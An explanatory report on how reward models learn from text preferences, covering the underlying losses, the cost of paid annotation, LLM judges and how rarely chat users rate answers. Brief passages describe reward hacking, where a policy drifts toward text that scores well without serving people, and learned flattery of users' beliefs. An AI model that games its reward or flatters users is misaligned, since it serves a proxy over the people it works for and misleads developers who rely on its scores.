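# Reward models trained on text preferences, and why chat users rarely rate answers

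## How a reward model learns from text comparisons

A reward model gives an answer a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI use these scores late in training to adjust tone, length, caution and general helpfulness, qualities that are easy to recognise but very hard to write down as rules. The scores are based on human judgements of written answers, which are scarce because most chat users never rate answers and careful comparisons by paid annotators are expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of preference in ordinary use, such as the hearts people tap and the complaints they type, and more recently what they copy and where they look.

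### One prompt and two answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that most later work adapts. The OpenAI team began with GPT-3, a language model that had only learned to continue text. If someone asks such a model for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy (an example from Lambert's 2025 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). So the first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate chosen answers. OpenAI's 40 contractors supplied demonstrations, and the training set covered about 13,000 prompts. The result was a model that answers questions. In the steps that follow, this chat model is called the policy, meaning the model being trained, and the reward model scores its answers.

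In one prompt, also from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The policy generates two answers. Answer A calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests practising once quickly, choosing the one or two points that matter most, and then resting. Answer B tells the user that they will be fine and should practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. An annotator picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the choice together make a preference pair.

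Nothing in B is false. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer in a pair is often only the better of the two, not correct in any absolute sense, and both may be good or both bad. Pairs are attractive because they are easy to judge. People are usually better at picking the better of two answers than at writing a full one, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives this as a main reason why preference data scale where demonstrations do not. A pair also contains an example of what to avoid, which imitation alone does not provide.

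### From choices to scores

The reward model is normally a language model with its last layer replaced. In place of a probability for every possible next word, the new layer outputs a single number, r, for the prompt and answer together. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, describe this as the mainstream design. At first the number means nothing. It acquires a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices:

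P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices people really made become probable under the formula. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is for each pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

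Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.69. If the annotator prefers A, the loss is −log(0.69), or about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the annotator had picked B, the loss would have been −log(0.31), or about 1.17. Training also corrects the scores more when the prediction is worse. The strength of the correction is proportional to the predicted probability of the answer the annotator rejected, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

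A single pair changes the model very little. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and from a set of that size the reward model can learn whatever text features correlate with being chosen. Developers want it to learn some of these features, but others are accidents of human judgement. Lambert lists long answers, certain formatting habits and flattery of the user's beliefs among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

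The formula uses only the difference between two scores, which matters a good deal for feedback from ordinary use. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have produced the same probability and the same loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that two reward functions predict identical choices if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Pairs can therefore show that A beats B for the anxious presenter, but not whether a score of 1.2 there means the same as a score of 1.2 on a question about tax.

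### Training the policy on the scores

In the last step, the policy generates answers to new prompts, about 31,000 in OpenAI's case. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model replaces the annotators in this step, so no person reads the answers. This makes the method efficient, but it is also its weakness, because the policy will drift towards any kind of text that scores well, whether or not people would like it. Raising a reward model's score without giving people what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

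The usual brake is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The policy is to maximise

average of r(answer) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price of moving. For a single answer the penalty is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become. If the policy now produces answer A ten times as often as it did at the start and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23, and A's score of 1.2 is worth 0.97. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the brake. It keeps the policy close to the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

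The method worked well enough to change the field. OpenAI's annotators preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and the researchers who instructed them. Developers have since added many more training stages, including reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the answer, but they still use preference training for everything a program cannot check.

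It is also possible to skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs directly. The idea is that, for any reward function, the best policy under the penalised objective above has a known mathematical form. One can turn that form around and read a reward off the policy's own probabilities. Write shift(y) for the logarithm of the policy's probability of answer y divided by the starting model's probability of it. The loss is then the Bradley-Terry loss with shifts in place of scores:

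loss = −log sigmoid(β × [shift(chosen) − shift(rejected)])

DPO trains a model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. According to Lambert, it tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but developers still use it widely because it is so much simpler. DPO needs the same pairs of answers, so it doesn't reduce the shortage of data.

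### Single marks and ordered grades

Pairs are natural in an annotation office. They are much less natural in a chat product, where a user normally gets one answer and, at best, leaves one mark on it. The simplest loss for such data is binary cross-entropy. Here the reward model's score, passed through the sigmoid, is the probability p that the answer earns a good mark:

loss = −log(p) for a good mark, −log(1 − p) for a bad one

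A's score of 1.2 gives a p of 0.77, so the loss is 0.26 if A is marked good and 1.46 if it is marked bad. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this loss at Meta to train a model that predicts whether an answer will receive a heart. They used it alongside a conventional Bradley-Terry model trained on annotators' pairs.

When one person compares two answers to the same prompt, the judge's generosity and the question's easiness affect both answers equally and drop out of the difference, but a single mark includes these effects. An effect that depends only on the prompt is harmless, because it doesn't change which policy is best. Problems arise when the circumstances are correlated with the kind of answer given. For example, if the policy mostly writes warmly to people who are already in a chatty, approving mood, the reward model will attribute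 the effect of their mood to the warmth of the answers. A missing mark is also ambiguous. In Meta's data, every answer without a heart counts as a zero, whether the user disliked it or just never thought of tapping anything.

Sun and van der Schaar, however, argue that for many uses only the order of the scores matters. They say a plain classifier, trained with preferred answers as positives and rejected ones as negatives, can get the order right and often does better than Bradley-Terry when the labels are noisy. But their argument concerns labels that came from comparisons, so it does not resolve the problem of mood and circumstance.

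KTO applies single marks to the policy directly, with no reward model and no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people experience outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. In KTO the reference point, z, is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from its starting model:

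loss = λ × [1 − sigmoid(±β × (shift(y) − z))]

The sign is plus for an answer marked good and minus for one marked bad. A good answer has to gain more probability than the general drift, and a bad one has to gain less. The weight λ can differ between good and bad marks, which helps when one kind far outnumbers the other.

In the paper's experiments, training without pairs worked surprisingly well. Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single marked answers and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, they could discard up to 90% of the good answers and still outperform DPO. KTO also gives very little weight to examples that are extremely hard for the policy to fit, which helps if those examples are mislabelled but hurts if they are merely difficult. The marks came from existing preference datasets rather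 than from thumbs in a live product, so the experiments show that the loss can handle single and imbalanced data, but not whether users' marks are worth learning from.

Grades on an ordered scale fall between a bare mark and a full ranking. *WildReward* (2026) uses four grades. Its ordinal loss respects their order without assuming they are equally spaced, and it takes the expected grade as the score.

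### What the text leaves out

All these losses can train a text-only reward model, whose input is the conversation and the answer, with nothing about how the user behaved. Meta's heart model is typical. Its input is up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt and the answer, and the heart is the label it learns to predict. A user's behaviour can therefore shape a reward model during training without being part of its later input.

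In the presenter example, two users could send the same message and get the same warm answer. One does the practice run and goes to bed, while the other skims the first line, decides the advice is useless and closes the window. A text-only reward model receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same score. If a hundred users receive that answer and thirty give it a good mark, the best available prediction for each user is a 0.30 probability of a good mark. The data don't show whether a given user read the answer, used it or gave up. Lambert similarly complains that preference modelling in general maps "text on a screen" to a number, while things outside the text influence the real decision.

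Annotators also judge answers without seeing how the advice turns out. The annotator who picked answer A did not have a presentation the next day and never found out whether the practice run helped.

Leaving behaviour out makes practical sense because it is harder to use as an input than as a label. During policy training, the reward model has to score large numbers of new answers that no user has seen, so there are no clicks or pauses to give it. A reward model that took mouse or eye movements as input could grade past answers, but somebody would have to supply or simulate those movements before it could score a new one.

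### Three kinds of feedback

The user with the presentation might tap a thumb or a heart, or choose between two answers if the product offers a choice. This is explicit feedback, a judgement that someone gives on purpose through a control. They might instead write back that the advice is fine but there is no time for a practice run. Approval, complaint or correction in the message directly after a model's answer, called the follow-up message, is verbal feedback. Or they might copy two sentences into their notes, scroll past the rest and leave. Those are behavioural signals, things a user does for another purpose.

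A thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows whether the user liked the answer, but usually not why. A follow-up message often gives the reason, but a person or another model has to interpret it. Copying an answer and leaving the chat take no extra effort, but their meaning is the least certain. A closed window can mean that the problem is solved or that the user has lost patience. What a developer can study also depends on the interaction log, which stores conversations and, if the company keeps them, actions in the interface. A log that holds only conversations contains written feedback but no copies or clicks.

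The literature blurs these distinctions badly, mostly by using the word "implicit" in different senses. Han and colleagues apply it to heart reactions, although users give these deliberately, by pressing and holding an answer and then selecting the heart. Their list of possible signals also mixes thumbs, the sentiment of the next prompt and whether the user comes back the following day. Many papers on chat logs reserve "implicit feedback" for what users write in their replies. Lambert uses "implicit data" for time on a page and closed tabs, but also for a question that the user repeats to the model. The "implicit reward" of Rafailov and colleagues is a score computed from a policy's probabilities and has nothing to do with users' behaviour. Two papers that report gains from implicit feedback may therefore have measured different things, which are prone to different errors. The terms "explicit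 feedback", "verbal feedback" and "behavioural signal" are less ambiguous.

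## What paid preference annotation costs

Developers can pay people to compare answers instead of guessing users' preferences from behaviour such as closing the chat window. The cost of a usable preference pair depends on how long each judgement takes, the annotator's hourly cost, how many people judge each pair and how many pairs pass quality control. Research teams often describe their annotators and discarded pairs in detail, but judgement times and wages are much harder to find, so any total is partly an estimate.

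### OpenAI's contractors

For OpenAI's 2022 campaign, Ouyang and colleagues hired a small team of contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They chose people who did well on a screening test, which measured how well candidates recognised sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. The researchers then trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room.

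A contractor read one prompt and ranked between four and nine answers to it. Ranking is a cheap way to get pairs, because four answers contain 6 possible pairs and nine contain 36. But these pairs overlap, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved this. Even so, 36 pairs from one ranking hold much less information than 36 pairs from different prompts.

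The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who were hired without the screening test and produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Yet most comparisons were judged by only one contractor "for cost reasons".

A rough calculation shows how that saving affected label quality. Suppose each contractor independently sides with the majority view with the same probability q. Two contractors agree if both side with it or both go against it, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726, and q is about 0.84. Roughly one single-judge label in six would then go against the majority view. A vote among three contractors would cut that to about one in fourteen, for three times the money. Real errors cluster on hard pairs, where several people make the same mistake, so extra judges probably help less than this.

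### NVIDIA's larger campaigns

The chipmaker NVIDIA paid for three to five people to judge each pair of answers independently in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of 40,476 pairs (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions compared answers from 17 language models. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding tasks, and the company Translated supplied those for tasks in 13 languages other than English. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific tasks, work experience in software engineering for coding tasks, and fluency in the language for multilingual tasks.

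Annotators had to mark one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or reject both. They could not choose a tie, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. The same guidelines required them to rate each answer on five scales and explain each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words before comparing the answers.

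The team then removed every pair for which at least one annotator had rejected both answers. For each remaining pair, it kept the three judgements closest to each other, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If those three spanned more than two points, it dropped the pair. A pair with judgements of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped, because the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. Judgements of −1, −1 and 1 pass, but their average rounds to zero, which makes the pair a tie. The team released the ties but did not train reward models on them.

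After filtering, agreement was very high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, but the filter almost guarantees this because it keeps the judgements that agree and discards the pairs on which they don't. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

For the previous campaign, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of only 0.489 for the raw judgements. It rose to 0.843 after the team kept the three closest judgements per task and dropped the 10% of tasks where the judgements varied too much, and to 0.878 after the team also removed ties, which were 22% of the remainder. This left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the tasks (0.90 × 0.78). The discarded pairs may include careless work, but they also include questions on which sensible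 people differ, and a reward model trained on the rest learns little about those questions.

Quality control also takes labour. For the ratings in *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed every annotation, and the vendor removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. *Omni-Reward* (2025) had three doctoral students write their own criteria and judge every item, but still discarded 23% of the items for invalid criteria and then 15% for conflicting preferences. IFLLM, a study of mouse and eye movements, had to filter out some of its crowdworkers.

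### From minutes to dollars

The four quantities combine in a simple formula:

cost per usable pair = (minutes ÷ 60) × hourly pay × judges per pair ÷ share kept

If an annotator paid $30 an hour takes 10 minutes per judgement, each judgement costs $5. Three annotators judging the same pair cost $15, and if 80% of pairs are kept, each usable pair costs $15 ÷ 0.8 = $18.75. At that rate, a dataset of 40,000 pairs, about the size of NVIDIA's, would cost $750,000. These figures are illustrative and don't come from NVIDIA.

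Ten minutes is a plausible guess for such a task. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 data, the conversation and the two answers together average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 English words. Reading them takes about four minutes at 240 words a minute, and the annotator needs more time to check facts and write a justification.

The $30 wage looks low for skilled work in late 2026. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) put the median advertised rate at $50 an hour on 5 December, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. The same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) put the median for coding work at $60. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, offered $50 to $60 in its listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* and asked for master's-level study or a bachelor's degree with two or three years' experience. It offered a mineral exploration geophysicist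 $80 to $90, according to AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*.

Rates vary even more in law, medicine and finance. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* (2026), median rates by platform for roles open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on Volga Partners to $300 on Surge AI. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) reported still higher listings. These are advertised rates, not wages paid, and many of the jobs involve writing test questions as well as comparing answers. Much annotation also happens where wages are lower. A fifth of the coding annotators in NVIDIA's 2025 campaign were in India and 15% were in Egypt.

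The table applies the formula to illustrative cases. The 70% share comes from NVIDIA's 2024 campaign, and the $50 and $60 wages come from the advertised medians. The minutes are assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Minutes | Hourly pay | Judges | Share kept | Per usable pair | 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no discards | 10 | $30 | 1 | 100% | $5.00 | $200,000 |
| Three judges, some discards | 10 | $30 | 3 | 80% | $18.75 | $750,000 |
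| Median advertised pay | 10 | $50 | 3 | 70% | $35.71 | $1.43 million |
| Coding specialists, long answers | 20 | $60 | 4 | 70% | $114.29 | $4.57 million |

Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in each make the most expensive case cost more than twenty times as much as the cheapest. Real budgets also have to cover the vendor's margin, screening, reviews and the time spent writing guidelines.

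### Why better models make comparisons dearer

Length is part of the reason. *DxHF* (2025), a study of annotation interfaces, describes the usual task as understanding the whole conversation, reading both answers and weighing several differences before giving one preference. Between NVIDIA's 2024 and 2025 datasets, the average conversation before the final answers grew from 711 to 2,638 characters, and the average answer from 1,483 to 1,695. Some of this growth comes from a change in prompt sources rather than progress in the models. But Wang and colleagues point out that as models improve, people give them harder tasks, such as complex coding and debugging, which need much longer answers.

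Harder tasks also need better-qualified judges. Most adults can tell when a chatbot has ignored their question, but it takes a chemist to notice a plausible mistake in a chemical synthesis. In the 2025 data, 62% of the justifications for scientific tasks contained words associated with correctness, compared with 49% for general tasks. An annotator who can't assess correctness has to judge by clarity, tone and length.

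Two good answers are hard to rank. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs. After very long texts were removed, 26% of the judgements were ties. A tie costs as much to collect as a clear preference, and often more because the annotator takes longer, but the standard pairwise loss can't use it. If the policy improves until most of its answers are good, a growing share of the annotation budget may go to comparisons that yield no training pair.

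### Annotators and users want different things

Even an expensive label records what an annotator chose while following instructions. NVIDIA asked its annotators to put helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They were normally to consider length and complexity only when the answers were otherwise tied, and to lean slightly towards the shorter answer if they considered the two equal. A user reading on a phone might care far more about length, and one trying to learn a subject might prefer the longer answer.

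The companies that manage annotators may also shape their choices. In the 2025 data, Scale AI's annotators most often called one answer "better", while judgements from Translated's annotators clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements. They add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers more alike.

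Annotators also did not need the answers they rated. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had to infer what a prompt's author wanted and could not see where the answer would be used. NVIDIA took its prompts from real chat logs but replaced the assistant's earlier replies with generated ones, so annotators judged conversations that no user had had. Its guidelines also told them to skip requests for medical, legal, financial and insurance advice, along with questions that required recent knowledge. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude many of the conversations in which a user has the most at stake.

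This distance can also help, because an annotator with a search engine and a duty to check facts may catch a confident falsehood that a grateful user would reward. Choices made in ordinary life don't automatically make good training data either. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained models on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, and in all three model families they performed worse than the same models without this training. Reddit votes reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness, which may partly explain the result, but the difference in style between Reddit comments and a chatbot's answers may also have contributed.

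### Labels from an LLM judge

The obvious way to save money is to replace the annotator with an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues put a price on this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They showed the model each pair of summaries twice, in both orders, because LLM judges tend to favour an answer for its position. With 830 tokens of input and 61 of output per call, GPT-4's prices at the time gave:

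2 × (830 × $0.03 / 1,000 + 61 × $0.06 / 1,000) = about $0.06 per label

One comparison of human labels with an LLM judge priced the human labels at Google Cloud's annotation rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. A text and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so one label would cost $0.67. The comparison left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the LLM judge. At the same rate, one judgement of an average item in NVIDIA's 2025 dataset would cost about $2.20, and three would cost $6.60.

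The cheaper AI labels produced a less accurate reward model. On held-out human preferences about helpful dialogue, it picked the preferred answer 67.8% of the time, against 76.0% for a reward model trained on human labels. But the policies trained with the two reward models performed about equally well. Human raters preferred the dialogue of the policy trained with AI labels to that of the starting model 63% of the time, and the dialogue of the policy trained with human labels 64% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to how useful it is in training.

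LLM labels have since become far cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues had a small model generate conversations and write two answers to each. An open model with 32 billion parameters then voted 32 times on every pair, in random order. The whole process cost about one cent per pair for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. To test what a fixed budget buys, the team used DPO to train models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either kind of data. Another LLM then compared these models' answers with reference answers.

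On helpfulness, most of the benefit from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the models stopped improving or got worse. One model's win rate fell from 88% to 79% when the team raised the budget to $1,000. Spending $1,000 on human data from NVIDIA's 2025 campaign barely helped, because it bought only 769 pairs. With 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data.

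The price assumed for human annotation in this comparison is almost certainly too low. Banerjee and colleagues used $1.30 per pair, an estimate from a 2022 project with crowdworkers. At least three people judged each of NVIDIA's pairs, so that price would cover at most about 43 cents per judgement, or 52 seconds of work at $30 an hour. At the illustrative $18.75 per pair, the 10,000 pairs would cost $187,500. On the other hand, an LLM graded the final models, and it may favour models trained on another LLM's choices. The researchers checked this LLM against two people on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with them roughly as much as they agreed with each other, but the sample was small and both people had co-written the paper.

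### Where human judgement still pays

Simply mixing human and synthetic data did not help. Banerjee and colleagues divided a $13,000 budget between the two in several proportions, and the mixture nearly always did worse than the better source alone. Lee and colleagues had earlier found no gain from training a reward model on both kinds of label.

Results are better when people judge the pairs the LLM is likely to mislabel. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft first had an LLM label every pair and trained a reward model on those labels. They then sorted the pairs by how far the reward model scored the LLM's preferred answer above the other one. Labels at the top of the list were mostly right. At the bottom, the rejected answer scored clearly higher, so the method flipped those labels automatically. People judged the doubtful pairs just above these. The researchers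 then trained a new reward model on the corrected labels and repeated the process, which matched the accuracy of full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the human effort.

In the illustrative campaign, 7% of $750,000 would be $52,500. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the pairs left for people are the hardest, which take longest and produce the most disagreement. The experiments also used older datasets with existing human labels, so success meant reproducing those labels, including any mistakes.

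Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, took the division of labour much further. Annotators verified a small reference set under a strict protocol. For each new pair, the researchers retrieved similar human-labelled pairs and gave them to a group of LLM judges as examples. They then looked for pairs resembling those on which the current reward model failed, and repeated the cycle eight times. A final stage expanded the collection to 26 million pairs without further human work. At release, the largest reward model trained on these data beat every earlier open one on seven benchmarks. When the team tested the method with parts left out, they found that the human annotation mattered, though annotators could consult language models as long as they made the final decision themselves.

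LLM judges can therefore take over most routine comparisons, especially when money is short and the relevant qualities are visible in the text. They are less reliable where the judge lacks the knowledge to spot an error. They also have biases. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers, and those of models trained to respond like it, above others. A developer needs human judgements for comparison to tell how much such biases have affected the labels. Like the annotators they replace, LLM judges have no information about whether an answer worked for the user.

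## How often users rate answers, and what stops them

A user who rates an answer gives the developer a free judgment that an annotator would charge for, and the user is also the person who needed the answer. If enough users did this, developers could avoid much of the cost of paid comparisons. Few do, although the exact share depends on what one counts.

### Messages, conversations and users

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of interaction logs from Cider Chat, a coding assistant in Google's internal programming software. Every answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The sample consisted of 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%) included at least one rating.

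The gap can be much wider. In 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, to the public. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports how often people rated its messages across 227,000 conversations, counted by user, by conversation and by message. It found that 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down and 19% of conversations contained one, but only 4.8% of the bot's messages received one (2.6% up and 2.2% down).

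These figures also show that ratings cluster. The conversations contained 5.2 million messages. If half came from the bot, it wrote about 11 per conversation. If each bot message had an independent 4.8% chance of being rated, about 42% of conversations would contain at least one rating. Only 19% did, and those averaged nearly three ratings each. Uneven conversation lengths explain some of this, but a minority of keen raters probably explains a good deal too.

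*BlenderBot 3* (2022), an earlier paper on the same chatbot, reports that the chatbot's first users rated 7.0% of the larger model's turns and 6.6% of the smaller model's. Some of these users came through a small advertising campaign.

Rates are lower in the more recent products. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, finds scientific papers and writes reports with citations. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* that users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of its reports. Their dataset covers 258,935 queries from February to August 2025, each of which produced a report, so 2% would be about 5,200 reports. At Meta AI, Han and colleagues counted hearts on about 0.1% of the model's messages.

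The highest rate comes from a system that asked users for a rating. In Amazon's 2017 Alexa Prize, a contest for spoken chatbots, the device asked users at the end of a conversation how much they would like to speak with the bot again, from 1 to 5. According to *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018), users gave a score in fewer than half of the conversations and quit the others without giving one.

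| Product | Signal | Denominator | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Heart | Model messages | About 0.1% | Han and colleagues |
| Cider Chat, 2025 | Thumb up or down | Turns | 0.6% | Nam and colleagues |
| Cider Chat, 2025 | Thumb up or down | Conversations | 2% | Nam and colleagues |
| Asta, 2025 | Thumb up or down | Reports | Under 2% | Haddad and colleagues |
| BlenderBot 3, first users, 2022 | Thumb up or down | Bot turns | 6.6% to 7.0% | *BlenderBot 3* |
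| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | Thumb up or down | Bot messages | 4.8% | *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* |
| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | Thumb up or down | Conversations | 19% | *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* |
| BlenderBot 3, August to November 2022 | Thumb up or down | Users | 31% | *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* |
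| Alexa Prize chatbots, 2017 | Score from 1 to 5, on request | Conversations | Under 50% | *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* |

The systems in the table differ too much for it to rank their interfaces. Some use a heart, which can only express approval, while others use thumbs up or down. An Asta report is a long document that someone may study for several minutes, while a chat turn may be a single line. Users also had different purposes, since BlenderBot's visitors had come to try an experimental chatbot and Google's developers were in the middle of their work.

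### The "1 to 3% of users"

The most widely repeated figure, that only 1 to 3% of users give feedback such as thumbs ratings, is missing from the table because nobody who repeats it gives a measurement. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the IFLLM dataset, gives this figure and cites *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models from users' complaints. *DRIFT* contains the same range but no data to support it. The citation nearest the figure, attached to the remark that most users are passive consumers, is a May 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa for Nebuly.

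Nebuly sells tools for analysing how people use language models, so it gains customers if companies believe that rating buttons fail. It has also given a different figure, less than 1% of users, in the announcement of a February 2025 talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025). The 1 to 3% figure is best treated as industry folklore, though it may be roughly right for some products.

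It is also vague, because a share of users means little without a time period. Someone who rates one answer a year counts as a rater for that year but not for almost any single week of it. The share of answers that get rated is also much smaller than the share of users who rate. If 2% of users ever rate, and each of them rates one answer in twenty, then 0.1% of answers get a rating, assuming that raters and non-raters use the product equally. That happens to match the rate of hearts at Meta AI.

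### Why more thumbs do not fix the problem

A large service can collect many ratings even when users rarely give them. If it gives a billion answers a day and users rate 0.1% of them, it still collects a million ratings daily. But the rated answers probably aren't typical, which makes the ratings a less reliable guide to answers overall. The probability that a user gives any feedback on a particular answer is called the propensity, and it likely depends on how the answer turned out. Selection bias is the error that arises because answers that receive feedback differ from those that don't.

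Suppose 90% of answers satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 2%. Of 10,000 answers, 9,000 satisfy and bring in 45 thumbs-up, while the other 1,000 bring in 20 thumbs-down. Thumbs-down make up 20 of the 65 ratings, or 31%, although only 10% of the answers failed. In general:

share of thumbs-down = f × b / (f × b + (1 − f) × g)

where f is the share of answers that fail, b is the propensity after a bad answer and g the propensity after a good one. The developer knows only the left-hand side. The same 31% would appear if both groups rated equally often and 31% of answers failed. It would also appear if satisfied users rated twice as often as dissatisfied ones and 47% of answers failed.

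Collecting more ratings does not correct this bias. The standard error of the 31% is about 6 percentage points with 65 ratings and about 0.6 points with 6,500, so the larger sample makes the estimate look ten times as precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

Comparing two versions of a model is safer if satisfied and dissatisfied users each remain as likely to rate answers as before, because both results are then distorted in the same direction. But an update can change how likely they are to rate. Suppose a new version cuts failures from 10% to 8%, but the remaining failures are more infuriating, so 3% of dissatisfied users now rate. Out of 10,000 answers, 46 get a thumbs-up and 24 a thumbs-down. The share of ratings that are thumbs-down rises from 31% to 34%, even though the new version fails less often.

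All of this happens outside chatbots too. Researchers who study online trading call it reporting bias. Microsoft's *Encourage explicit feedback on individual system outputs*, a guideline for designers of AI products, cites a 2008 paper on it by Dellarocas and Wood.

The direction of the bias in chat products is not obvious. Wang and colleagues write in the DRIFT paper that people who give explicit feedback tend to hold extreme opinions, but they offer no evidence. On BlenderBot 3, thumbs-up slightly outnumbered thumbs-down. The balance can be very different in written replies. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of follow-up messages from the developers they studied, and found about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive. Replies alone would suggest much lower satisfaction than thumbs alone, and neither necessarily reflects how satisfied people were overall.

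Some people are also more likely to rate answers than others. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a survey of 526 ChatGPT users in which frequent users were more likely to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though the association was weak. *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes how this difference could reinforce itself. In its account, training on heavy users' ratings suits the model to them, so casual users get worse answers and leave without comment, which makes them even rarer in the next round of data. The post argues for this plausible mechanism but does not measure it.

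Thumbs are still informative about individual answers. Three crowdworkers judged each message in a sample from BlenderBot 3. The majority rated messages that users had liked "good" more often than other messages, and disliked ones much less often. The Alexa Prize scores were less reliable. Some plainly bad conversations got good scores, and the scores did not correlate with conversation length or with the approval users expressed while chatting. But Alexa users had to rate a whole conversation with one number, whereas a thumb applies to a single message.

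### What people do instead of rating

Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 78 survey respondents who had not used any of ChatGPT's feedback features why they hadn't. The most common reason, given by 27 people, was that they did not know about the features. Another 7 were unsure how to give feedback, 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and felt no need. Only one person was dissatisfied but thought that feedback would change nothing.

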